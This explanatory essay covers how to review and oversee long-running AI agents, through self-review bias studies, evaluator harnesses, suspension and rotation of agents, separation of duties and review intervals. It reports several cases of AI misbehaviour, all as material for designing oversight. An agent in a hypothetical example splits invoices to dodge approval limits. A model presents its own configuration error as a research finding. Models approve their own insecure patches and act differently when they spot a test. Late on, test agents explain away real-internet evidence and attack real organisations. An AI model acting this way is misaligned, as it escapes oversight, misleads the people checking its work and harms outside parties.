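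An agent might skip an instruction to verify, so the harness can also enforce the checks. It could give the fifth session read-only access to both databases until the session has recorded the result of each check.

The evidence for this layout is fairly good for the limits field, at least in artificial tasks, but weak for the other fields. Fixed fields did not help KC and Budathoki's agents solve more jobs than free text did, and Liu's ledger did not help agents discover rules. The doubts field also depends on the agent having doubts. If the fourth session had never noticed the missing postcodes, it would have listed all 41,200 records as copied and left the field empty. The fifth session, running on the same model, might have been satisfied with its sample of 50, which is a reason to also have the work reviewed by a session that did not do it.

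## Reviewing an agent's work with a fresh session or a different model

Suppose the agent moving customer records says it has finished, and the user wants the copying program checked before Maria Chen approves any deletions. The agent itself is the easiest reviewer to use because it already has the program and its history in context, but it is also the most likely to repeat the original mistake. Other reviewers have less in common with the agent, though they usually know less about the work too.

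| Reviewer | What it knows about the work | What it shares with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same session, rereading | Everything in its context | The history, the model and the training |
| A new session with the full history | The same, as a record to read | The model and the training, plus the old reasoning once it has read it |
| A new session with only the product | The program, and perhaps the user's request | The model and the training |
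| A different model | Whatever the user provides | Probably much of the training material |
| A person | Whatever they have time to read | Little, unless they start from the agent's own account |

All the reviewers in the table except the original session are fresh reviewers, which are people or models that did not help produce the work they judge.

### How models rate their own actions

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges an action differently when the action appears as its own. In one test, a model wrote a patch, a program change meant to fix a bug. The researchers then asked it to score the patch out of ten for correctness, either in the same conversation or in a new one with the patch pasted in. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on programming and on simulated office tasks such as handling email.

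Models tended to give the same patch a higher score when it appeared as their own work. The increase was largest for patches that didn't work, so the scores became worse at separating good patches from bad ones. When the model scored patches in a new conversation, a patch that passed the project's tests scored higher than one that failed 99% of the time, counting a tie as half. That fell to 92% when the model scored its patch in a follow-up message, and to 89% when it wrote and scored the patch in a single reply.

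The bias also affected how models judged risky actions. The researchers hid instructions in code files that led models to write insecure patches, then asked whether to approve the patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch was presented as its own work. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own latest action. The opposite shift, with the model rating an action as riskier when it was presented as its own, was five to ten times rarer.

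Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch usually changed the average score by less than half a point. The patch's position in the conversation had a much larger effect, though in the programming tests this was mainly true when the model had actually written the patch. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored GPT-5's patches, it distinguished good patches from bad ones equally well in either position. A developer who tests a reviewing model only on code it didn't write could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own code.

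Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before scoring insecure patches and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. They conclude that too little reasoning is not the main problem. That makes sense if the bias comes from the conversation, because the model has still just offered the patch as its answer, however long it reasons. But the researchers have not identified the cause, and more reasoning did weaken the bias in some cases.

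The conversations in these tests were short, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the bias may be larger or smaller after a day's work by a newer agent. But avoiding it takes very little work, since a harness can copy the action into a new context before asking for a judgement.

### Planted errors and four kinds of review

A reviewer also has to find errors, which is harder than scoring a patch. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. One error made a program count Saturdays as working days. The same model then reviewed all 30 pieces in four ways, three times each.

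Song scored each review with F1, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports. If a piece has five planted errors and a reviewer reports four problems, only one of which is a planted error, precision is 25% and recall is 20%. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum:

2 × 0.25 × 0.20 / (0.25 + 0.20) ≈ 0.22, or 22%

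F1 is high only when both percentages are high, so a reviewer can't get a good score by complaining about every line.

| Who reviewed the work | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new session with only the product | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| The same session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| A new session with the product and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| The same session, a second time | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

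The new session given only the product did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than a single review in the same session. This experiment therefore does not show that a fresh session is better for someone who wants only one review.

In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the new session beat all three alternatives and came first in all three runs. In an updated version, Song reports that it came first only in the first run, and that its advantage over the other two kinds of review came from that run. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so they may not have been what the model wrote. That run had a low score, and all three advantages would still have been significant with it included.

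Even the surviving result depends heavily on the first run, in which the new session scored 37.2% and the second review 18.7%. In the next run the scores were 25.0% and 22.5%, and in the last they were level. Language may also have affected the results, because the material was in Korean and the new sessions reviewed it in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean.

The experiment may also underestimate the value of a fresh session. The errors were planted, so the agent hadn't reached them by its own reasoning and then defended them. Song also launched a separate session through Claude Code for every review, so the "same session" may have read its history as text. Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias in a slightly different situation. Song cites a test by Tsui (2026) of 14 models that do not reason before answering. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of errors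 in their own output that they could correct when someone else presented the same errors.

All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. The scoring may explain some of the misses, because it matched findings to errors by location and wording. It would also have counted any real but unplanted error as a false alarm. Still, one review that finds no errors is weak evidence that the work is sound.

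Showing the new session the original request did not help, and may have hurt, but a reviewer could spot many of the planted errors, such as a contradiction, from the product alone. A reviewer can't tell that an agent has broken the rule "delete nothing from the old database" unless it knows the rule, so it needs the user's instructions, even if it never sees how the agent interpreted them.

### A builder and an evaluator

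In March 2026 Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a harness that uses separate agents to build and to evaluate work. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it even when it was obviously mediocre, particularly in visual design, where no test can show conclusively whether the work is good. Separate evaluators also tended to be generous, but Rajasekaran found it much easier to make them sceptical than to make a builder criticise its own work.

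The first full version used Claude Opus 4.5 and worked in stages:

1. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
2. The builder proposes what to build next and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and they revise it until they agree, before the builder writes any code.
3. The builder writes that part, checks it and hands it over.
4. The evaluator opens the app in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it on several criteria. If any grade is too low, the builder gets a detailed list of faults to fix.

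Rajasekaran asked both this harness and a single agent for a program that lets people make retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its central feature didn't work because the characters did not respond to the controls. The harness produced a game he could play, although he got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. Nextpoint's *Article Review* gives the cost as $9 for the single agent and $200 for the harness.

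That comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. The planner had expanded the request into 16 features over ten rounds of work, so the harness also had a better plan and far more time. The comparison also used only one pair of runs, judged by the person who built the harness.

The evaluator's fault reports are better evidence. In a later test with Claude Opus 4.6, the harness built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The builder used most of that time and tested its work before handing it over. The evaluator then found faults that a user would have noticed within minutes. It reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

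In early runs, the evaluator found real problems but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Its testing was also superficial. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before he found its grading reasonable, so some of its scepticism came from a person. Even then, it missed bugs in features several menus deep.

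The evaluator was also less fresh than a reviewer who first sees the work when it is finished, because it had helped define what counted as finished. Agreeing on that definition in advance guards against a builder who quietly lowers the standard later. But if an agreed test for the customer migration counted records and ignored postcodes, both agents could approve the work while the postcodes were missing.

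With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into short rounds and moved the evaluator to the end. The builder could now often handle tasks that had needed the evaluator with Opus 4.5, and he considered the evaluator an unnecessary expense on those. It still helped with the parts that the builder couldn't do reliably alone. Whether an evaluator is worth its cost depends on the model, as it does with context resets.

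### When both reviewers miss the same error

The main objection to using one model to check another is that both may miss the same errors. Suppose an agent's work contains 200 errors, and each of two reviewers misses 30% of them, or 60. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer also misses 30% of the first reviewer's 60, so neither finds 18 of the errors, or 9% of the total.

But if some errors are hard for both reviewers to catch, the second might miss 60% of the errors the first missed. Then 36 errors remain, or 18%, even though each reviewer is as good as before.

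| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Errors that neither finds, out of 200 | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 18 | 9% |
| 60% | 36 | 18% |
| 90% | 54 | 27% |
| 100% | 60 | 30% |

A weaker model can therefore be a better second reviewer than another copy of the first model. With a 60% overlap, the copy would miss 36 of the 60 remaining errors. A weaker model that misses 40% of all errors, independently of the first model, would miss only 24. It would be the better choice unless it missed more than 60% of errors or raised so many false alarms that nobody read its reports.

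Shared blind spots also make the work look cleaner than it is. With a 60% overlap in what they miss, each reviewer finds 140 errors, and 116 of these are the same. A standard estimate of the total multiplies the two counts and divides by the number in common, which gives about 169 (140 × 140 / 116). The reviewers have found 164 different errors between them, so only about five would seem to be left, when there are actually 36. The estimate is too low because the method assumes that the reviewers are independent.

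Copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes, because checking an answer partly means working it out again, and whatever misled the first copy is likely to mislead the second. Switching to a related model may not help much. Khullar and colleagues cite Spiliopoulou and others (2025), who found that models favoured text from their own family as well as their own text. They also cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's preference for its own answers did the most damage when those answers were wrong.

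Using a more capable reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this either. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models did not have less of this preference and could have more.

These studies measure favouritism, not whether models miss the same errors. Two models could each prefer their own writing and still notice different bugs. The 60% in the example is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the models and the job. A developer could estimate it by planting 100 errors, having both reviewers check the work separately, and counting how many of the errors the first reviewer missed the second also missed. The estimate would be too low if agents' natural errors are harder to spot than the planted ones.

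### Work that a second copy might wrongly approve

If a reviewer favours its own model's work, it may also choose that work over a better version by a person. People still do some jobs better than models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported how six models did on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to communicate effectively, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one.

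A second copy of the model, asked to choose between two such charts, might prefer the cluttered one, either because it recognised its own output or because it had the same taste. A new session would help with the first cause if the bias depends on how the work appears in the conversation, but it wouldn't change the model's taste. If the model overvalues completeness, for example, the copy might give the cluttered chart full marks for completeness and mark down the designer's. A user who wants the clearer chart would have to include clarity in the criteria or judge the charts personally.

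In the same round of tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A fresh session that read only the final report might well accept that finding, because a 22% failure rate is plausible. It would need to see the settings or the cut-off answers to catch the mistake. Withholding the agent's reasoning protects the reviewer's independence, but the reviewer still needs the evidence to check the work.

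### Checking against something outside the model

Song's paper went through several rounds of the method it recommends. One fresh session found 15 errors in a draft. Another, focused on the references, found 10 more problems, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. Both sessions could read the same reference list, so changing the assignment apparently helped even though the model was the same.

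Two serious errors still reached the published first version. It claimed that the new session had come first in every run, and it attributed two figures to Tsui that do not appear in Tsui's paper. Song found these errors only after going back to the experiment's records and checking every citation against its source. A session that has only the manuscript can't check whether a figure appears in the cited paper, though it can notice that the figure looks odd.

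Original records can expose an error that every model would overlook, because their contents don't depend on a model's judgment. Tests can do the same if they check the right thing. Testing may explain much of what Rajasekaran's evaluator achieved. It ran on the same kind of model as the builder, but when it dragged a clip along the timeline and the clip didn't move, it could identify the fault without judging whether the code looked right.

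This kind of evidence may also help the original agent accept a correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had models write texts under rules that a program can check, such as a minimum length. When a text broke a rule, they offered the model an edit that the program had confirmed would fix it. PulseAugur's *Study finds no self-preference bias in LLM text revision* reports that, across 85 comparisons, models rejected these edits about as often when judging neutrally as when they had written the text. When models rejected edits to their own text, they nearly always cited a flaw in the edit.

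This is compatible with the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. In the editing test, a program had already located the error and somebody else had proposed the repair, so the model only had to accept it, whereas in the patch test the model had to notice the problem itself. Together, the results suggest having a fresh reviewer look for errors and the original agent, which knows the project best, repair them.

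For the customer migration, the fresh reviewer could be a new session with the user's instructions, the copying program and read-only access to both databases. It would decide what to check before reading the agent's notes. It might then compare every field in a few hundred records and find the missing postcodes, which it could easily overlook if it only reread the program. A model from another company could separately review something else, such as whether the agent took any action the user had forbidden.

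### Where a person adds most

A person is the most independent reviewer on the list, and can ask the user what an unclear instruction meant. Like a doctor starting a shift, a human reviewer should look at the evidence before reading the agent's summary. People have far less time than models, so teams may be tempted to show them only the cases where two models disagree.

In the example with a 60% overlap, it would be a mistake to show a person only the work the models disagree about. Both models find 116 of the 200 errors, and the agent can fix those. They disagree about another 48, which only one of them finds. Neither finds the remaining 36, so the person would never see them. To have any chance of finding those errors, the person also has to check some of the work that both models approved, preferably a random sample.

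## Leave and rotation for AI agents

Someone who checks a random sample of an agent's finished work can find wrong answers, but may not notice that the work depends on records only the agent has. Compulsory leave exposes this kind of dependence in people. A company could check for it in an agent by suspending the agent and having someone else do its work from the official records.

An agent is harder to put on leave than a clerk because any stored passwords, scheduled programs or other agents acting on its requests can remain active after its session ends.

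### Suspending an agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical agent pays about 60 supplier invoices a day. It compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, pays it through the bank and records the payment in the accounts. A manager must approve any invoice above $10,000. The agent also keeps its own notes, which it reads at the start of each session.

The company could suspend it in five steps:

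1. Copy the agent's notes, its logs and the list of its scheduled programs to a place where the agent can't change them.
2. Cancel its access to the bank, the accounts and the mailbox, stop its scheduled programs, and block requests from it to other agents. Banks have to close the same gaps when an employee is on leave.
3. Give the stand-in, which may be a person or another system, separate access and the official records: the supplier register, purchase orders, delivery records, approvals and bank statements. Withhold the agent's notes.
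4. Have the stand-in do each day's work and list whatever it can't complete or reconcile, without inventing a way round the problem.
5. At the end, open the notes and look for an explanation of each item on the list.

Over two weeks, the list might include these four items.

| What comes to light | What the agent had been doing |
|---|---|
| The register gives one bank account for Hartley Paper, but the last three payments went to another | It received an email about a new account and recorded the change only in its notes |
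| A $14,000 cleaning invoice goes to a manager for approval, although the same firm's earlier invoices never did | It paid each one in two halves of $7,000 |
| By the fourth day, $2,150 of payments are on the list of unmatched items, which is usually empty | A program it had scheduled moved unmatched items to a holding account every evening |
| A caterer reports that the company has paid $600 too much | It deducted credits that the caterer sends in separate emails |

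A reviewer who compared the Hartley Paper invoice with the amount paid would have found nothing wrong, because the amount was right. The stand-in notices the new account number because it has only the register to work from. The new account may be genuine, or a fraudster may have sent the email, so somebody should hold the payment until they have phoned Hartley Paper on the number in the register. Without that call, the stand-in would have paid the account in the register, which is the wrong one if the new account is genuine.

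The agent was right about the caterer and the stand-in was wrong, but the company should still write the arrangement down, because the next session might lose the note. The split cleaning payments broke the approval rule even if the reason for them was innocent, such as a note that large invoices take too long.

The suspension has to outlast the slowest check. If suppliers send statements once a month, two weeks may not be enough. But an agent's work leaves records that a clerk's often doesn't, so the company can also run the exercise on past work. The stand-in takes last month's 1,300 or so invoices, decides from the official records what it would have paid, and compares that with what the agent did pay. The stand-in makes no payments, and the agent keeps working. This would probably expose the changed bank account and the split payments. It could miss the evening program, which goes on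 clearing the list, and it wouldn't show whether the company can manage without the agent.

Both versions are easier if the agent never holds the authority to pay. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, describe a system in which the agent only proposes payments. A separate program checks each proposal against the company's limits and approvals, then issues a single-use permission for that exact amount and recipient. Each agent has its own identity and a named human owner, so the company can suspend one agent without disrupting the others. A payment counts as complete only when the goods have arrived and the records agree. The company also writes manual procedures for the work in advance and keeps enough information for an independent program to repeat each decision.

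Gong and colleagues tested the permission system on 48 invented cases, 36 of which were attacks such as a changed recipient or a reused permission. An agent with direct access let all 36 through, an agent whose own software made the checks let 20 through, and the separate program stopped every one. All three accepted the eight legitimate payments. The test used no live model, and Gong and colleagues note that they would expect perfect scores from a mandatory check. The test therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often a real agent would need it or what a suspension would uncover.

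### Four things a company can rotate

When a bank moves a loan officer, her knowledge, habits and private notes all leave the post together. The parts of an AI agent are easier to replace separately. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness that runs the loop, and a scaffold of additional software that supplies tools and memory. A company can replace the model and keep the memory, or replace the memory and keep the model. It can also start a new session or put a different person in charge.

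| What the company replaces | What stays | Errors this could expose | Errors likely to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session | Memory, model, owner | A misreading that existed only in the running context | Anything the old session saved in its notes |
| The stored memory | Model, owner | Private arrangements and false notes, such as an unverified bank account | Mistakes the model makes each time it sees the same document |
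| The model | Memory, owner | Habitual mistakes that the new model doesn't share | False notes that the new model trusts |
| The human owner | Session, memory, model | Permissions nobody needs, outdated instructions, exceptions the last owner allowed | Errors in work that neither owner examines |

A second copy of the same model with the same memory is a weak stand-in because it is equivalent to the case in the first row of the table. The copy reads the note about Hartley Paper's new account and pays into that account, so everything still reconciles. Removing the notes helps, but the copy may still misread the same invoices, since reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same errors. The company needs to remove the memory to expose undocumented arrangements, and use a different model or a person to expose the model's own mistakes.

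An operator can measure how much an agent relies on its notes by having copies of it reprocess last month's invoices. If a copy with the notes disagrees with the original on 4 invoices out of 1,300, that is roughly how much the model's answers vary by chance. If a copy without the notes disagrees on 30, about 26 decisions probably depend on the notes, and a person can review those first. A different model, also without the notes, might disagree on 45. Some of the additional disagreements would be the new model's mistakes, so the count alone doesn't show which model is better.

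Companies don't always choose when to rotate a model, because a software provider may move its customers to a new one. *Control 2.6*, part of an unofficial framework for financial firms that use Microsoft's agent software, recommends recording the exact model version behind each agent and retesting the agent after any change, including one the provider makes. Without that test, the company takes on the risks of a new model but gets little of the benefit, because nobody compares the new model's decisions with the old one's.

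The evidence from banks is most relevant to replacing the human owner. An owner who knows that a colleague will take over in June has the same reason as a loan officer facing rotation to disclose problems before her colleague does. The handover may also give her a reason to neglect anything that will go wrong after June.

### Rotation as a defence against collusion

Rotating people between jobs also breaks up corrupt relationships, and some researchers want to rotate AI agents for the same reason. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest an AI equivalent for each of the measures that governments and companies use against collusion. They sort the measures into five groups: sanctions, rewards for confessing or informing, monitoring, market design and governance.

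Staff rotation belongs to the last group. Regulators move their staff so that nobody gets too close to the industry they oversee. For AI, Idowu and colleagues propose rotating model versions, the partners each agent deals with and how overseers are set up. A company could also retrain agents on new data or move them to other tasks. Overseeing agents would rotate too, because an agent that has learned to spot known forms of collusion may miss new forms.

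In the invoice example, the agent that checks payments might learn over months to accept whatever the paying agent sends. Pairing the paying agent with a different checker each week would make it harder for such an understanding to last. But if all the checkers run on the same model, the new one may respond just as the old one did. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents built on one model are more likely to settle on the same strategy without communicating, and cite work by Keppo and others (2025) in which a mixture of algorithms reduced collusion. That finding supports using a variety of agents, which a company could do without rotating them.

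They also describe a problem with penalising agents that applies equally to rotation. A developer can change a model by 1%, give it a new version number and present it as a new agent. A bank knows whether it has moved a loan officer, but it can't tell from a new version number whether a model's habits have changed.

Idowu and colleagues describe no trial of rotation, and neither they nor Gong and colleagues suspended a working agent and counted what its stand-in found. The case for leave and rotation therefore rests largely on analogy with people. A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could plant 20 false notes and hidden arrangements in the memories of several invoice agents, then suspend some agents, change the model in others and leave the rest unchanged. They would record how many of the 20 were found, how long that took, and how many legitimate payments went wrong in the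 meantime.

### Separation of duties has been measured

Separation of duties, a related control, has better evidence behind it and can stop a bad action before it happens, whereas leave exposes it afterwards. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a system with four roles for agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action. A gate, which is an ordinary program with fixed rules, allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records later.

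Jing tested it on 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the gate by writing it in an unusual form. Of those attempts, 117 could have run.

| Protection | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of each command | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

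A sandbox is a part of the operating system that limits which files a program can change. It accounts for the whole fall from 30.8% to 7.7%, since nothing else changed between those two versions. The earlier versions differed in several ways, so the figures can't show how much of the fall from 98.3% came from dividing the roles.

The sandbox also blocked six of 54 tasks. The gate let agents work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox didn't let them write to it. Matching the two sets of permissions might prevent some of these blocks.

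The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. In the real sandbox, 5 of 66 relevant attacks had an effect, which is almost the same rate, but the simulation and the real sandbox often gave different results for the same attack. In one case, the real sandbox let a command delete a file outside the agent's folder because the file was on another disk.

Two of the faults Jing found would matter for payments. In the first version, an agent could get approval for one file and then swap in another before running it. Adding a check of the file's exact contents just before it ran raised the share of such tampering the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. A later version let an agent reuse an old approval, until Jing made each approval valid only once. An invoice agent in a system with the same faults could get approval for $500 and pay $5,000, or pay the same invoice twice.

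Entries also disappeared from the audit record without warning when programs wrote to it at the same time. Two programs lost almost 10% of entries, and eight lost 31%. A stand-in relying on such a record while an agent is on leave would assume that actions with missing entries had never been documented, or would never learn of them at all. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses but made writing about four and a half times slower.

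Jing also gave three models a written instruction to require approval before anything dangerous, with no gate. They failed 90% to 100% of the time on the disguised attacks. However, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that the agent might approve its own request, so a model that followed the instruction and asked first could count as a failure. The result is therefore a poor measure of whether models follow the instruction, though it is a good argument against letting agents approve their own requests.

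Jing's tests do not include agents that collude to defeat the controls. If the planner could persuade another agent to grant approvals, dividing the roles would give little protection. Rotating partners should help most in this situation, which remains untested.

### Whether an agent behaves better when it expects review

The Argentine loan officers reported problems early because their reputations could suffer if a successor exposed the problems. An agent has no salary or next posting to lose. But developers train models partly by rewarding work that passes a check. This training could make a model more careful when its instructions mention a reviewer, but it could also make the model better at producing work that looks right to a reviewer.

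Developers and outside testers have reported that recent models sometimes comment that a task looks like a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and that in some experiments models behaved better when they did. This suggests that expecting scrutiny can affect how a model behaves. It also makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret, because an agent that recognised the test might have behaved worse on a real task.

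A small calculation shows how much this matters. A company thinks there is an 80% chance that its agent always respects the approval limit, and a 20% chance that it does so only when it recognises a test. It sets a test that the second kind of agent would recognise nine times in ten. If the agent passes, the chance that it is reliable rises only to about 82%:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82

With a more realistic test, which the second kind of agent would recognise only one time in ten, a pass would raise the figure to about 98%. Bad behaviour can be ambiguous too, because a model that treats the scenario as fiction may do things it wouldn't do to a real supplier.

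Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits, since agents may learn to behave well only when they predict scrutiny. For the invoice agent, the company could choose real payments at random after the agent has made them, so the agent can't tell in advance which ones will be checked. The company can also tell the agent, truthfully, that a reviewer may examine any payment, which might make it more careful with all of them. The company still wouldn't know how the agent behaves once compaction has removed the warning from its context.

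Researchers could test whether the prospect of a successor itself affects agents by giving three groups of them the same invoices with different instructions. They would tell one group nothing about a review, tell another that a different model takes over on Friday, and tell the third only to check its work carefully. The third group is necessary because the announcement of a successor may work only as a reminder to take care. The researchers would need to compare payments as well as disclosures, since an agent could write fuller notes and keep splitting invoices.

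### What American bank rules cover

The Federal Reserve's 1996 guidance on leave, SR 96-37, concerns employees, so a bank that gives a clerk's work to an AI agent has nobody in that post to send on leave. But the guidance also covers people who can influence those carrying out transactions. An employee who can rewrite the agent's instructions therefore arguably holds a sensitive post and should still take the two weeks of leave.

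The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with two other regulators in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It covers quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as a formula for credit risk. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls through its ordinary risk management.

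SR 26-2 sets no enforceable requirements, even for the models it covers, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Its nearest equivalent to a fresh reviewer is "effective challenge", critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. A bank could reasonably choose to apply that standard to an agent.

Despite the exclusion, agents remain subject to the general expectations for managing risk at banks, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The firm also notes that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of agentic AI.

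One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has since given its examiners a framework that does cover agents. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published in November, uses that phrase for what most people call AI. It suggests that a bank's controls could tighten as the possible consequences of an agent's failure grow, however simple the agent is. A basic agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, an agent that pays invoices deserves close attention even if its work is routine.

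According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, banks may document and test how they would suspend their more consequential agents and keep the work going. The framework sets no binding requirements and treats suspension as a response to failure, whereas compulsory leave removes someone whose work appears to be in order. A bank that already rehearses a suspension could get much of the benefit of leave from the same exercise by withholding the agent's notes from the stand-in and listing whatever doesn't reconcile.

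## How often a long agent run should stop for review

A bank might rehearse suspending an agent once or twice a year, which is too seldom to catch a mistake in this morning's payments. An agent that runs for a day or more also needs short stops so that someone can check its work before it continues. Stopping more often takes more of a reviewer's time but gives an undetected error less time to do harm. Simple algebra can find the interval that best balances the two, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold for agents, so a fixed interval is rarely the best rule.

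### A simple model of the interval

This illustrative model uses made-up numbers. Suppose a reviewer checks an agent's work every T hours. If the work contains an error, each check finds it with probability p, regardless of how many earlier checks missed it.

An error can arise at any moment between two checks, so on average the next check comes T/2 hours later. It takes an average of 1/p checks to find an error (four if p is 0.25), and every check after the first adds another T hours. The average detection delay is therefore:

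T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

With a check every eight hours, an error goes uncaught for an average of 4 hours if the reviewer finds every error, 12 hours if the chance of finding it at each check (p) is 0.5, and 28 hours if p is 0.25. Raising p can therefore help as much as checking much more often. A reviewer with p = 0.25 would have to check every 3.4 hours to cut the average to 12 hours.

Now suppose each review costs C, the agent makes λ errors an hour, and each error costs c for every hour it goes undetected. The total cost per hour is:

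C/T + λcT(1/p − 1/2)

A longer interval lowers the first term, the cost of reviews, and raises the second, the cost of errors. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the best interval:

T = √(C / (λc(1/p − 1/2)))

Let c be 1 and C be 0.5, so that a review counts the same as leaving one error undetected for half an hour. If the agent makes one error every 50 hours (λ = 1/50), the best interval between reviews is about 7 hours for a reviewer who finds every error and about 4 hours for one who finds half. A less reliable reviewer should check more often because each review misses more errors. In Song's experiment, a fresh session found about 27% of the planted errors, and at that rate the best interval would be under three hours.

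Rough estimates of these quantities are good enough, because an interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%. C needs to include only the fixed cost of a stop, such as the time a reviewer takes to get to know the project. It can leave out the time spent reading the work, because the total amount to read is the same however the reviewer divides it up.

### Where the model fails

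The model assumes that a reviewer who misses an error has the same chance of finding it next time. If p is 0.5 for every error, only about 3% of errors remain after five checks. But suppose half the errors are obvious to this reviewer and half are invisible. The reviewer still finds 50% on the first check, so p looks the same, but finds nothing on the next four, and half the errors remain. Checking more often won't help with those, although a reviewer with different blind spots might.

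Another assumption in the model is that harm builds up hour by hour. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database at ten o'clock, a review at noon can't prevent any of the harm.

Finally, it makes more sense to set the interval by work than by time, because an agent can do far more in an hour than a person can. If an agent works eight times as fast as the one in the example, makes errors eight times as often, and builds on each error eight times as quickly, then λ and c are both eight times as large. The best interval falls from 7 hours to 53 minutes, but the agent does the same amount of work between reviews.

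Running several agents at once has a similar effect. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

### Better times to stop

The agent that moves customer records could stop after copying its first 500, however long that takes. In the earlier example, 312 of 41,200 copied records had lost their postcodes. If the faulty records were spread evenly, a reviewer who compared every field in the first 500 with the originals would have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one. The agent could then correct its program before copying the rest. An early stop is especially useful for repetitive work, because a fault in the method is present from the start. Later stops can be further apart.

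A review before an irreversible action is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average. Suppose there is a 1% chance that deleting an old database is a mistake, the mistake would cost $50,000, and a reviewer would catch it half the time. The review then saves $250 on average (0.01 × $50,000 × 0.5). Making the action reversible, for example by keeping the deleted records for 30 days, is often cheaper than a review.

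An agent should also stop when it meets evidence that contradicts its instructions or assumptions. If the new database has more records than the old one, the agent has misunderstood something about the job, and everything it does next may depend on that mistake. But an agent can explain the evidence away, as the crew at Three Mile Island did with the hot drain pipe. The harness should therefore also stop the run automatically in some cases, such as when the record counts don't match or the agent connects to a system that isn't on an approved list.

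When the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Test agents that explained away the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that needed a stop of this kind and didn't get one. In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find hidden text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They got into real organisations' systems in three cases, and Anthropic later found a fourth. Each run involved a single agent and lasted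 roughly 10 to 34 hours.

At action 81 of 1,881, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that a website's defences seemed like those of the real internet. One action later, it wrote that if the site was real, its plan would be a real attack, which would not be acceptable. It then decided that the site was probably simulated. About 1,300 actions later, it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It assumed that the security scanners that installed the package were scripted parts of the exercise.

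Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, while the original had clearly said so for only 1% during the run. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to say whether each result was real and the original often didn't address that. But the original saw the same results and described 72% of them as part of a simulation.

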